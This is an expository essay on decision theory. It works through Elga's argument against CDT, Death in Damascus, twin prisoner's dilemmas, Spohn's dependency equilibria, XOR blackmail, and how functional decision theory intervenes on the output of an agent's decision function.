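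Elga proves that no theory of a very broad kind can give both answers. The theories he has in mind value an option by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it, and they use one method of supposing for every problem. EDT and the standard versions of CDT all qualify. Whatever the method is, it yields some set of probabilities like these:

| Supposing that she... | D and H | D without H | H without D | Neither |
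|---|---|---|---|---|
| **raises her hand** | *a* | 0 | *b* | *c* |
| **keeps it down** | 0 | *e* | *d* | *f* |

The zeros are there because, if D holds, she raises her hand exactly when H is true. In the first problem, raising her hand is worth *a*, the probability that D is true, and keeping it down is worth *d* + *f*, the probability that D is false. So the first answer requires *a* > *d* + *f*. In the second problem, raising her hand is worth M(*a* + *b*), and keeping it down is worth M*d* + T. The dominance principle favors keeping it down however tiny T is next to M, which requires *a* + *b* ≤ *d*. Putting these together,

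*a* ≤ *a* + *b* ≤ *d* ≤ *d* + *f* < *a*

and *a* would have to be smaller than itself.

EDT avoids the problem by rejecting the second answer. CDT with small miracles rejects the first, which has an odd result. Suppose an agent is 90% confident of D and thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or not. Half of her confidence in D is in pasts that lead her to keep her hand down, where raising it would take a miracle and so make D false. Endorsing D is therefore worth only 0.45. By the same reasoning, denying D is worth 0.55, so she denies D despite being 90% confident that it is true.

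Defenders of CDT have tried several responses. Cian Dorr argues that the past in a deterministic world depends counterfactually on what we do now. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz observes that CDT gives the answers Ahmed wants if it is stated in terms of such counterfactuals. This version would also go some way towards recommending cooperation with any copy who shares the agent's past, and it isn't clear how much of CDT would remain.

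Other proposals change the zeros. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz considers the idea that the laws specify what would follow if one event replaced another. Such laws could entail both that the agent lowers her hand and what would have happened had she raised it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Williamson and Sandgren, offers impossible worlds as one of two repairs. A theorist who uses impossible worlds can no longer object that only her opponents ask an agent to suppose the impossible.

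Sandgren and Williamson have also taken the opposite approach. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), as Elga summarizes it, they propose that the agent leave out of her calculation any combination of act and circumstances that she thinks the laws rule out. If the same rule applied to exact copies with faultless machines, the two cells in which they choose differently would be left out, and cooperating would win.

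In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) challenges a different part of Elga's proof, the assumption that the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. An agent who faces a good predictor learns something about the prediction as she makes up her mind, so the causal value of her options can shift while she deliberates. Fusco calls this decision dependence.

Her example is a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% confident that she will stay there tonight. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the woman would go there. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As the woman settles on staying, she grows surer that the money is in Hoboken, which makes staying look even better. In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in the woman's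 bank account if she predicted that the woman would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. Going is now worth $5 more whatever the woman believes, so she takes the bus, growing surer on the way that there is no $20. She started both problems with the same beliefs and chose differently, and each choice was right by the beliefs she held when she acted. According to Fusco, Elga has shown that no single set of probabilities can justify both of his answers, but an agent who *starts* from a single set may still give both.

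This works well in New Jersey, where the story allows a mistaken prediction, though it would be surprising, and the woman can hold the prediction fixed while supposing either journey. It is doubtful that it works for Elga's pair. Holding the past fixed there means giving H the same probability in both rows, so that *a* + *b* = *d*. Then *a* can't exceed *d* + *f*, so endorsing D can't be worth more than denying it, however the agent's beliefs have changed. Suppose she is still 90% confident of D and has become certain that she will raise her hand. Endorsing D is worth 0.9. But if she had kept her hand down after a past like that, something would have broken the laws and her denial of D would have been true, so denying D is worth 1. Fusco grants the verdict on the first bet for the sake of argument and stays neutral on whether the past or the laws would have been different, but a causal theorist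 who wants to *derive* the verdict has to take a position on that question.

Decision dependence doesn't help Suzie either. Her first bet is worth $9 more than the other at every probability of P, so by the causal calculation she still takes the sure loss. Similarly, in the twin case, a causal reasoner who is about to defect becomes convinced that her copy is defecting too, which changes how much she expects to get but not which option she prefers. James Joyce has a blunter defense of CDT, which Fusco reports with some sympathy. He argues that if D is true, one of the agent's two options is physically impossible for her, though she doesn't know which, so she isn't really facing a decision and may ignore the columns in which D holds. This protects CDT but implies that deterministic agents never decide anything, and the players in the twin prisoner's dilemma are deterministic by stipulation.

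### An appointment with Death

The causal calculation at least gives steady advice in the problems so far, but it doesn't in Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor, and he must go to the city where he predicted yesterday that she would be. If they end up in different cities, she lives, which she values at $1,000.

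Let *p* be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Because she holds his location fixed, staying is worth 1000(1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth 1000*p* − 1. Suppose that she is 90% sure she will stay, and so 90% sure that he will be in Damascus. Then staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. But once she inclines toward Aleppo, she has reason to expect him there, and staying looks better. On Joyce's account she goes on revising until the two options are equally good:

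1000(1 − *p*) = 1000*p* − 1, so *p* = 0.5005

At that point CDT permits either staying or fleeing. If she flees, she pays a dollar and still dies, in Aleppo. An agent who treats Death's location as depending on her choice sees that she dies either way, so she stays and saves the dollar.

The loss of a dollar is a weak objection to a theory, and Ahmed strengthened it by adding a coin to the case. Fleeing is now free, and a man named Rhinehart offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1, which she can toss to choose her city. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin but not how it lands. Buying it gives her an even chance of living; otherwise, she is certain to die.

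Under CDT, she should not buy the coin. Staying is worth 1000(1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth 1000*p*, so whatever *p* is, at least one of them is worth 500 or more. Tossing the coin is worth the average of the two, which is always 500, minus the dollar it costs, or 499. So she keeps her dollar, believing that one of the cities offers her at least an even chance of survival, and dies in whichever she picks. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin. Schwarz, discussing a similar case from Ahmed that Yudkowsky and Soares use, says that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets it wrong.

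The Death in Damascus problem can also be posed with a copy in place of Death. Suppose that two deterministic copies receive the same input, and each must choose the left door or the right. If they choose different doors, each wins $1,000; otherwise they win nothing. Without a source of randomness, they always choose the same door. If each bought her own random coin for $1 and used it to choose, they would differ half the time and each would make $499 on average. But each holds the other's choice fixed and calculates that one of the doors is worth at least $500 to her, which is more than $499, so she declines the coin. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the copies' interests don't conflict. They fail because each reasons as if she could choose a different door from her copy without the coin.

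Levinstein and Soares have one more variation, which returns to dominance. The agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where those who die get to talk to the gods. Her payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aleppo** | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| **Damascus** | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| **Olympus** | −1 | −1 | 500 |

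Olympus is worse than either city in every column, so every standard version of CDT forbids it. But Death will be wherever she goes, so only the diagonal outcomes can happen, and she gets 500 on the mountain and nothing in the cities. Levinstein and Soares specify that the cities dominate Olympus only "according to CDT counterfactuals". An agent who treats Death's location as changing with her own choice would rank Olympus first.

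### Not knowing which copy one is

Some people have tried to reach the cooperative answer without giving up CDT. They argue that an agent with an exact copy can't tell which of the two she is, so her act may have effects she hasn't counted.

The idea does best in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor works by running a perfect simulation of the agent, and that the agent thinks it 50% likely that she is the simulation. If she is, then taking one box *causes* the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If she is the real player, taking one box costs her $1,000. Provided she wants the real player to be rich, whichever one she is, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

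½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

and it doesn't matter what she expects the other one to do. So CDT recommends one-boxing.

The case for one-boxing depends on the proviso. If she wants money only for herself, she gains nothing from anyone's box in the half of cases where she is the simulation. The first term is then zero, and one-boxing is $500 worse than two-boxing.

The twin prisoner's dilemma makes the proviso false by stipulation, since each copy wants only her own money. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether she is player one or player two. In either role, she gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other copy does, so her uncertainty makes no difference. Cooperating would cause the other copy to get a million dollars. The agent doesn't know which room that money would go to, but she is certain that she won't be the one who receives it, so it gives her no reason to cooperate.

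### Copies that care about each other

If the trouble is that the copies don't care about each other, Schwarz proposes making them care. He takes seriously the argument that evolution or an engineer would favor cooperators because they fare better than defectors against their own kind, but he replies that one can get the same behavior by adjusting what agents want. If he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

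In Schwarz's version of the dilemma, the copies serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Schwarz says that silence becomes the dominant option for a prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. With his numbers, it is only weakly dominant. If the clone stays silent, their combined sentence is two years if the prisoner also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, it is ten years either way.

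In the dollar version, the agent can care much less about her copy and still cooperate under CDT. Whatever the copy does, an agent who cooperates gives up $1,000 and sends her copy an extra $1,000,000. Under CDT, she should therefore cooperate if she values a dollar for her copy more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

This seems sensible as advice to an engineer, and it may explain why people cooperate as often as they do. But it doesn't answer the original question of what an agent should do when she wants only her own money and has to choose now. Schwarz accepts this, and tells a reader under his post that the selfish prisoner should confess, though he agrees that those who stay silent fare better.

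An agent who values her copy's money has a reason to cooperate even when the copy has received a different input and she knows that it will defect. She ends up with nothing but is content because the copy has $1,001,000. A selfish agent who cooperates because the two choices must match has no reason to cooperate in this case, since the choices can now differ.

Caring about the other copy's winnings doesn't help in the game with the two doors, because each copy already wants what the other wants. If each counts the other's winnings as her own, a win is worth $2,000 to her instead of $1,000, but she still calculates that one door or the other is worth at least $1,000 and the coin only $999. She declines the coin, and both copies walk through the same door.

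## Treating one's own choice as evidence about the copy

An agent who follows EDT buys the coin. Choosing either door would be evidence that her copy chooses the same one, so each door is worth nothing to her. Buying the coin would be evidence that her copy buys one too, so the coin is worth $499.

In the prisoner's dilemma, how similar the other player must be before EDT recommends cooperating depends on the payoffs. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, so that T > R > P > S. Suppose the agent thinks that the other player will match her with probability *p*, whichever act she takes. Then

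value of cooperating = *p*R + (1 − *p*)S

value of defecting = *p*P + (1 − *p*)T

Cooperating is better when *p*(R − P) > (1 − *p*)(T − S), which rearranges to

*p* > (T − S) / ((R − P) + (T − S))

With the dollar payoffs, T − S is $1,001,000 and R − P is $999,000, so the threshold is 1,001,000/2,000,000 = 0.5005, the same figure Lewis's inequality gives. In the prison example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, T − S is eight years and R − P is four, so the threshold is two thirds. A partner who matches 80% of the time is similar enough, but 60% would be too low.

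The threshold is above one half in every prisoner's dilemma, because T − S is always larger than R − P, but it is always below 1. An exact copy with the same input therefore passes it whatever the payoffs, even if mutual cooperation is only slightly better than mutual defection.

The same textbook has an argument for two-boxing that also applies here. Suppose the agent has a friend who knows what the copy will do. Whichever choice the copy will make, the friend would advise the agent to defect. The agent can work this out without hearing from her, so it seems that the agent should take the advice now. A defender of EDT can reply that if the copy takes the same advice from its own friend, the agent and the copy get $1,000 each. The causal theorist will answer that each still got $1,000 more by defecting than they would have by cooperating.

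### Superrational players

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a more direct route to cooperation. He imagined "superrational" players, who are perfectly rational, know that the others are too, and assume that rational players facing the same problem reach the same answer, as good mathematicians do working on the same sum. In a symmetric game, a superrational player considers only the outcomes in which everyone follows the same strategy, and picks the best of them. She therefore cooperates with another superrational player, but defects against an ordinary game theorist because she has no reason to expect the same answer from him.

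Ordinary game theory also predicts that two rational players will make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, since both will defect. But each player compares her options while holding the other's choice fixed, and the agreement is only a result of the analysis. Hofstadter's player assumes that the choices will agree before she works out which one is best.

The answer that everyone reaches can be to act at random. In Hofstadter's platonia dilemma, a trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to anyone who sends a telegram, provided that nobody else does. If all twenty reach the same yes-or-no answer, nobody wins. The superrational solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only on a one, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. Deterministic copies would need an external source of randomness, such as dice, to do this, just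 as they need coins to choose different doors.

It is a strong assumption that equally rational people reach the same answer. Philosophers who have thought hard about this dilemma still disagree about it. The assumption is unnecessary for copies with the same input, because they make the same choice even if their shared procedure is bad.

Lawrence Davis and Roy Sorensen argued for cooperation on the grounds that people in the same decision situation act in the same way, which Spohn (2007) calls the mirror principle in *Dependency Equilibria*. Spohn agrees with their conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because mutual defection satisfies the principle as well as mutual cooperation does. He also doubts that the principle can be applied where the players' situations differ, and he wants a theory of rationality from which cooperation follows.

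### Dependency equilibria

His theory modifies the standard idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing her strategy while the other's stays the same. Spohn drops the assumption that the players' choices are probabilistically independent. Let *q* be a joint probability distribution over what the two players do, and let *q*(*b* | *a*) be the probability that the second player does *b* given that the first does *a*. As a first attempt, *q* is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act *a* that the first player performs with positive probability and every alternative *a*′,

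Σ_b *q*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ_b *q*(*b* | *a*′) *u*(*a*′, *b*)

where *u* is her utility, and if the corresponding condition holds for the second player. In other words, whatever a player might actually do has the highest expected utility conditional on her doing it.

This doesn't work if *a*′ has probability zero, because *q*(*b* | *a*′) is then undefined. Spohn's official definition therefore approaches *q* through a sequence of distributions *q*₁, *q*₂, …, each of which gives every combination of acts some positive probability. The distribution *q* is a dependency equilibrium if some such sequence converges to it and

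lim Σ_b *q*ᵣ(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ lim Σ_b *q*ᵣ(*b* | *a*′) *u*(*a*′, *b*)

for every *a* with positive probability in *q* and every *a*′, with the same condition for the other player.

To see that certain mutual cooperation meets this definition, take a small number ε and assign these probabilities to the four cells of the twins' table:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
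| **Agent defects** | ε² | ε |

As ε shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top left cell approaches 1. If the agent defects, her copy also defects with probability ε/(ε + ε²) = 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1. If she cooperates, the probability that her copy does too also approaches 1. In the limit, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000 for both the agent and her copy. Spohn proves more generally that any combination of acts at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation qualifies because both players prefer it to mutual defection, which is a Nash equilibrium.

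But mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium. The proof uses a different sequence, in which each player occasionally cooperates by mistake, independently of the other. If the agent cooperates, her copy is still almost certain to defect, so her expected payoff from cooperating approaches zero.

Many other equilibria lie between these two. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, Spohn finds one for every *x* from 0 to 1 in which each player cooperates with probability *x*. If one player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2, and if she defects, the other cooperates with probability *x*/2. Both acts are therefore worth 1 + *x* to her. When *x* is one half, the other player's act matches hers with probability 0.75 whichever act she chooses. This is the threshold for these payoffs, so an EDT agent would be indifferent between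 the two acts.

The definition also admits some strange dependencies. The later paper *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, describes a game in which two players win only if they make the same choice. In one equilibrium, each player is sure that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does. Each therefore expects to get nothing whichever choice she makes, so neither has a reason to change.

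Spohn has therefore shown that cooperation *can* be rational for players with suitable beliefs. If the players know that they are exact copies with the same input, and trust their machines, they have a reason to reject the sequence of independent slips. Each player, supposing that she cooperates, should suppose that the other does too, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. This follows from their being copies, since the definition of a dependency equilibrium does not itself exclude mutual defection.

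### Looking for a cause behind both choices

Spohn first thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them as nonsense. Each player's choice seems to depend on the other's, which looks like a causal loop. He later decided that the correlation between the choices could come from a common cause. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, he tries to show how an agent could take account of this correlation without believing that she influences the other player.

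Standard causal models treat the agent's act as having no causes within the model, so the act can't share a cause with anything else. Spohn adds the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires from which she chooses. In the resulting reflexive decision theory, the decision situation causes the act and may have other effects.

One of his examples is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $1,000 if, at midnight, he firmly intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make him ill for three hours but do no lasting harm. The scientist can reliably detect the intention, and she pays soon after midnight whether or not he later drinks. By noon, drinking can't affect the payment. But if he decides before midnight whether to drink, one decision situation can lead to both the payment and the drinking.

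The agent compares his options by removing the decision situation from the causal diagram and drawing an arrow from the act to the decision's other effects. This arrow may represent only that the act and those effects have a common cause, not that the act causes them. In his calculation, the payment then varies with whether he drinks the toxin, and Spohn concludes that it can be rational to drink it, and to take one box in Newcomb's problem, within causal decision theory.

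In the prisoner's dilemma, Spohn supposes that the two players' decision situations have a common cause. He suggests that two criminals with a long career together might come to believe that their choices are linked, and needn't give up that belief when the police put them in separate cells. In his view, each is free to keep this link and cooperate, or to break it and defect.

This is harder to apply to exact copies, because neither is free to break the match, and copies built independently have no common cause. Even when copies share a common cause, a causal theorist can say that the copying happened before the agent began to deliberate, so she should hold it fixed. In the toxin puzzle, the agent's own decision situation causes the payment, but one copy's decision situation has no effect in the other's room.

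### An agent who knows what she will do

EDT doesn't require the agent's choice to cause her copy's choice, but it does require her to be unsure what she will do. The probability that the copy cooperates given that she cooperates is the probability that both cooperate divided by the probability that she does. If she is certain that she will defect, the divisor is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares state EDT with the proviso that the agent doesn't consider acts of probability zero. Defecting is then the only act she considers, so she defects.

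The same problem arises without copies. Suppose an EDT agent can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. She can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Spohn pointed out in 1977 that sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own acts can lead an EDT agent to choose any available act, whatever else she knows.

The usual reply, that nobody is completely certain of what she will do, is least convincing for a deterministic agent who knows her own code and present input. If she concludes that the code returns "defect", she can no longer evaluate cooperating, and the reverse holds for "cooperate", so either belief would make itself true. She may avoid this by comparing her options before she works out what the code returns, but then her choice depends on the order of her reasoning.

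Spohn's sequences are one way to define the missing probabilities. Another is to use Popper measures, which take conditional probabilities as basic and can define them even when the condition has probability zero. Spohn and colleagues show that the two methods give essentially the same dependency equilibria. With either method, an agent who is certain to defect can ask what her copy does if she cooperates. But the mathematics allows both possible answers, that the copy cooperates too and that it still defects.

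A little uncertainty does not solve the problem either, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with the cosmic ray problem. An agent again chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then almost certainly mean that a ray had hit her and that she would lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1. Her fear is accurate, because she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her.

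If she had started out believing that she almost always takes the $100, she would have been afraid to take the $1 and so would have done better. EDT doesn't require her to hold the bad belief, but it gives her no way to correct it. Under CDT or FDT, she would ignore the correlation, take the $100 and prove the belief wrong.

Rare faults can lead an EDT agent to defect against her copy. Suppose each machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault that reverses its choice, independently of the other machine. The agent has nearly finished working through her code and is almost sure that it returns "cooperate". If she defected, either her code returns "defect" after all, in which case her copy would defect too, or her machine had a fault, in which case her copy would almost certainly cooperate.

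Let *x* be the probability of the first explanation, given that she defects. Defecting is then worth about $1,001,000 − *x* × $1,000,000, which is more than the value of cooperating once *x* falls below 0.001. This happens when she assigns a probability below about one in a trillion to her code returning "defect". She then prefers to defect, and because her code carries out this reasoning, it doesn't return "cooperate" after all.

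An EDT agent's belief that she will defect is stable. If she is nearly certain that her code returns "defect", she would take her own cooperation as a sign of a fault and still expect her copy to defect. She cooperates only while she is slightly unsure what her code will return. The required doubt is tiny, but a deterministic agent who knows her own code might be able to eliminate it.

### Lesions and termites

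The best-known objection to EDT concerns smoking. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking didn't cause cancer, and that a genetic disposition caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that EDT seems to recommend that those people quit anyway, because smoking would still be evidence that they would get cancer.

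In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal cancer, while everyone else has a 1% chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. If she thinks people smoke exactly when they have the lesion, the evidential calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem and favors refraining. But refraining doesn't remove the lesion, so the agent gives up something she enjoys only to avoid evidence that she has the lesion, which Lewis called managing the news.

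Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defense, which Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire (the "tickle") and infer that she probably has the lesion. Once she knows this, smoking is no further evidence of cancer, so it is permissible under EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defense and recommend that philosophers abandon the example. They add that if everyone followed EDT and refrained, smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

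An exact copy, by contrast, notices whatever inclination the agent notices in herself, and their choices still match. Her act stays informative until she knows enough to deduce it. Eells used this further knowledge to argue that EDT supports two-boxing. As Spohn explains it, an agent who knows exactly which decision situation she is in learns nothing about her circumstances from her act. But a deterministic agent who knows that much may also know what she will do, and every other option then has probability zero.

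It might therefore seem that EDT can distinguish copies from lesions by asking whether a correlation survives ordinary self-knowledge. XOR blackmail, a case that Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein, shows that this test isn't enough. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

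- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and won't pay.

She receives a letter explaining all this. Given that she has received it, if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, and if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So an EDT agent pays, even though paying doesn't affect whether she has termites.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. An agent who always refuses to pay loses $10,000 on average, all of it to termites. An agent who always pays is just as likely to have termites, but she also receives a letter whenever her house is sound, which costs her another $990 on average. The only other difference is that a letter is good news for her and bad news for the agent who refuses.

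The tickle defense doesn't help her, because she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. Richard Jeffrey's ratification test doesn't help either. An act passes that test if it still looks best to an agent who is sure that she will choose it. She is sure that she will pay, and paying still looks best, so it passes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop her is to make her certain that she won't pay, so that paying has probability zero and she can't consider it, but then she gets the right answer only because somebody gave it to her in advance.

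Paying is correlated with termites only once she has the letter. Before it arrives, her disposition to pay gives her no evidence about her house. A defender of EDT could therefore have her use her earlier beliefs to evaluate her response, but that changes the theory, since she would no longer be acting on everything she knows.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish what depends on the agent's decision function from what doesn't. A predictor reasons about what the agent will do, and a copy runs the same function, but a lesion does neither. Yudkowsky had earlier illustrated the difference by offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, because this wouldn't affect the lesion. She would also commit to cooperating with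 her copy if she could do so before being copied, since both copies would inherit the commitment. But this test of whether she would commit in advance would fail to identify the dependence between her and an independently built copy on the other side of the universe, because her commitment would have no effect there.

EDT uses only the agent's probabilities. In XOR blackmail, the probability of termites given that she pays is zero. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the probability that her copy defects given that she cooperates is also zero, as long as neither machine can fail. These probabilities don't reflect that her copy is computing the same answer as she is and that the termites aren't computing anything.

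## Supposing that the shared function gave another output

An agent who follows FDT builds that difference into her model of the world. The model contains a variable for the output of her decision function, with arrows running from it to everything that computes the function. One arrow goes to her own act and another to her copy's, but none goes to the termites. To evaluate an option, she sets the variable to that option and follows the arrows.

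The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method for ordinary causes. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities for any values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it). The probability that all the variables take a particular set of values is the product of the probabilities given by these rules.

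A causal theorist might draw the twin prisoner's dilemma with four variables. S is the program that somebody loaded into both machines, A is the agent's act, C is her copy's act and V is her payoff. Arrows run from S to A and C, and from A and C to V. So

P(S, A, C, V) = P(S) · P(A | S) · P(C | S) · P(V | A, C)

Suppose the agent doesn't yet know what the program will do and gives probability *p* to its cooperating. If she learned that A was "cooperate", she could reason back to S and forward again to C, and she would become certain that her copy cooperates. Pearl's *do* operator works differently. To evaluate do(A = cooperate), she deletes the rule that normally determines A, writes in "cooperate", and recalculates only what lies downstream. The factor P(A | S) drops out:

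P(S, C, V | do(A = cooperate)) = P(S) · P(C | S) · P(V | A = cooperate, C)

S keeps its old probabilities, so C does too, and the copy still cooperates with probability *p*. The agent's action is treated as if it had been set from outside, so it gives her no evidence about the program.

### The two equations

Yudkowsky and Soares use this operator to define both theories:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

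FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph and x is what she has observed. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the supposition after the bar. "Argmaxₐ" means the act *a* that makes this value highest. ACT stands for her physical act and OBS for her observation. The quoted text in the second equation is the label of the variable in her graph that stands for whatever FDT returns when given P, G and x.

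Under CDT, an agent sets her bodily movement, and under FDT she sets the output of her function. The equations also treat observations differently. A CDT agent updates on her observation x, while an FDT agent has a separate variable for each possible observation and uses x to pick which one to set. This second difference doesn't matter as long as both copies see the same thing.

The agent can evaluate the second equation without running FDT inside FDT, even though FDT appears on both sides and makes the equation look circular. She can have a variable for an output without knowing its value, just as she can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. She tries each act as the variable's value, compares the results and returns the act with the best one. The graph also contains a variable whose label mentions the graph, which looks circular too. But the label only has to describe the graph accurately,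 and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. Programmers use the same trick, called quining, to write programs that print their own source code.

### Where to intervene

For the twin dilemma, let F be the output of the shared function on the shared input. The FDT agent draws arrows from F to A and C, and from A and C to V. Her diagram has the same shape as the causal theorist's, with F in place of S, but she intervenes on F. Setting F changes both players' acts, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. The causal theorist intervenes on A, which doesn't change C, so *p* is the same in both of the causal theorist's hypotheticals and defecting yields $1,000 more.

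Setting F to anything but its actual value means supposing something impossible, because F is a mathematical fact about what this program returns on this input, whereas S is a physical fact about which program is in the machines, and someone could have loaded another one.

Intervening on F avoids two of EDT's difficulties with copies. An FDT agent who is certain that she will defect can still evaluate cooperating, because she overwrites the value of F, however improbable the new value was. She also doesn't take her own defection as a sign that her machine has a fault, because each machine's fault is a separate variable in her graph, with no arrow from F. So when she sets F to "defect", she expects her copy to defect as well.

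The graph can also represent a copy that is only partly reliable. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Their graph has an extra variable, X, for the random process that decides which. Both F and X have arrows to the opponent's act. With the dollar payoffs, the two hypotheticals are

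- F = cooperate: 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $800,000
- F = defect: 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000

With Soares and Fallenstein's own payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent still cooperates, but by a much smaller margin.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. F has arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction, and a second variable makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99. Setting F to "one-box" gives an expected payoff of $990,000, and setting it to "two-box" gives $11,000. An EDT agent gets the same figures by conditioning on her act.

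An FDT agent can work out in advance that she will one-box, so she is 99% sure that the million is already there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still one-boxes at the last moment, because she doesn't carry that confidence over into the hypothetical in which she takes both boxes. For her to take both, her function would have to return "two-box", and in that hypothetical the million is probably not there. If she did carry her confidence over, as in the causal calculation, she would value two-boxing at $991,000 and one-boxing at only $990,000, so she would take both boxes.

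In XOR blackmail, F has an arrow to the prediction but not to the termites. The prediction helps determine whether the letter comes. In the agent's hypotheticals, paying costs her money without making termites any less likely, so she refuses. *Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts the $1,000 even when no letter arrives, which overstates the cost of paying but doesn't change her decision.

### From timeless decision theory to FDT

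Yudkowsky proposed intervening on the function some years before FDT was named. His early post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* advises an agent to choose as though she controlled the output of the computation she implements everywhere it runs, including in simulations. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) presents the theory as an extension of causal decision networks, which are causal graphs that include the agent's options and payoffs. The network represents the decision-maker as one of several correlated computations. The theory recommends one-boxing and cooperating in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it agrees with CDT in Solomon's Problem, which is similar to the smoking lesion.

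*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains why an agent can't do without graphs and simply infer what follows from each choice. Suppose she knows that she always takes the most valuable option, that one option is worth 7, and that another, A6, is worth 6. If she supposes that she takes A6, she can validly infer that A6 is worth at least 7, which she knows to be false. Setting the variable by surgery deletes the rule that links her choice to the options' values, which blocks the inference.

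Soares and Fallenstein drew the twins' graph with a variable for the shared algorithm. They credited the idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to Spohn, and treated it as one of two ideas behind UDT. The other was to choose a whole policy in advance. They wrote that nobody yet had a satisfactory formal version.

In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares named the relation subjunctive dependence and made the graph an explicit input to their theory, FDT. In timeless decision theory, the agent conditions on the known starting point of her computation, whereas in FDT she uses her observation only to select a variable.

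In 2020, Levinstein and Soares restated the theory in terms familiar to causal decision theorists, many of whom describe an agent's uncertainty using dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis specifies what the world would be like if the agent performed each of the acts open to her. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the conditionals begin "if my algorithm returned this act on this input", but the agent still intervenes at the same place in the graph as in the 2010 version. Levinstein and Soares also allow the agent to be uncertain which graph is correct, and acknowledge that a full theory would need an account of similarity between algorithms.

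### What if she used a different function?

It may seem that the agent could avoid supposing the impossible by supposing instead that she runs a different function. Her function can't return a different output, but she could have been running another function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, in which the agent works out how well she would do with each of a list of other functions, then acts as the best of them would.

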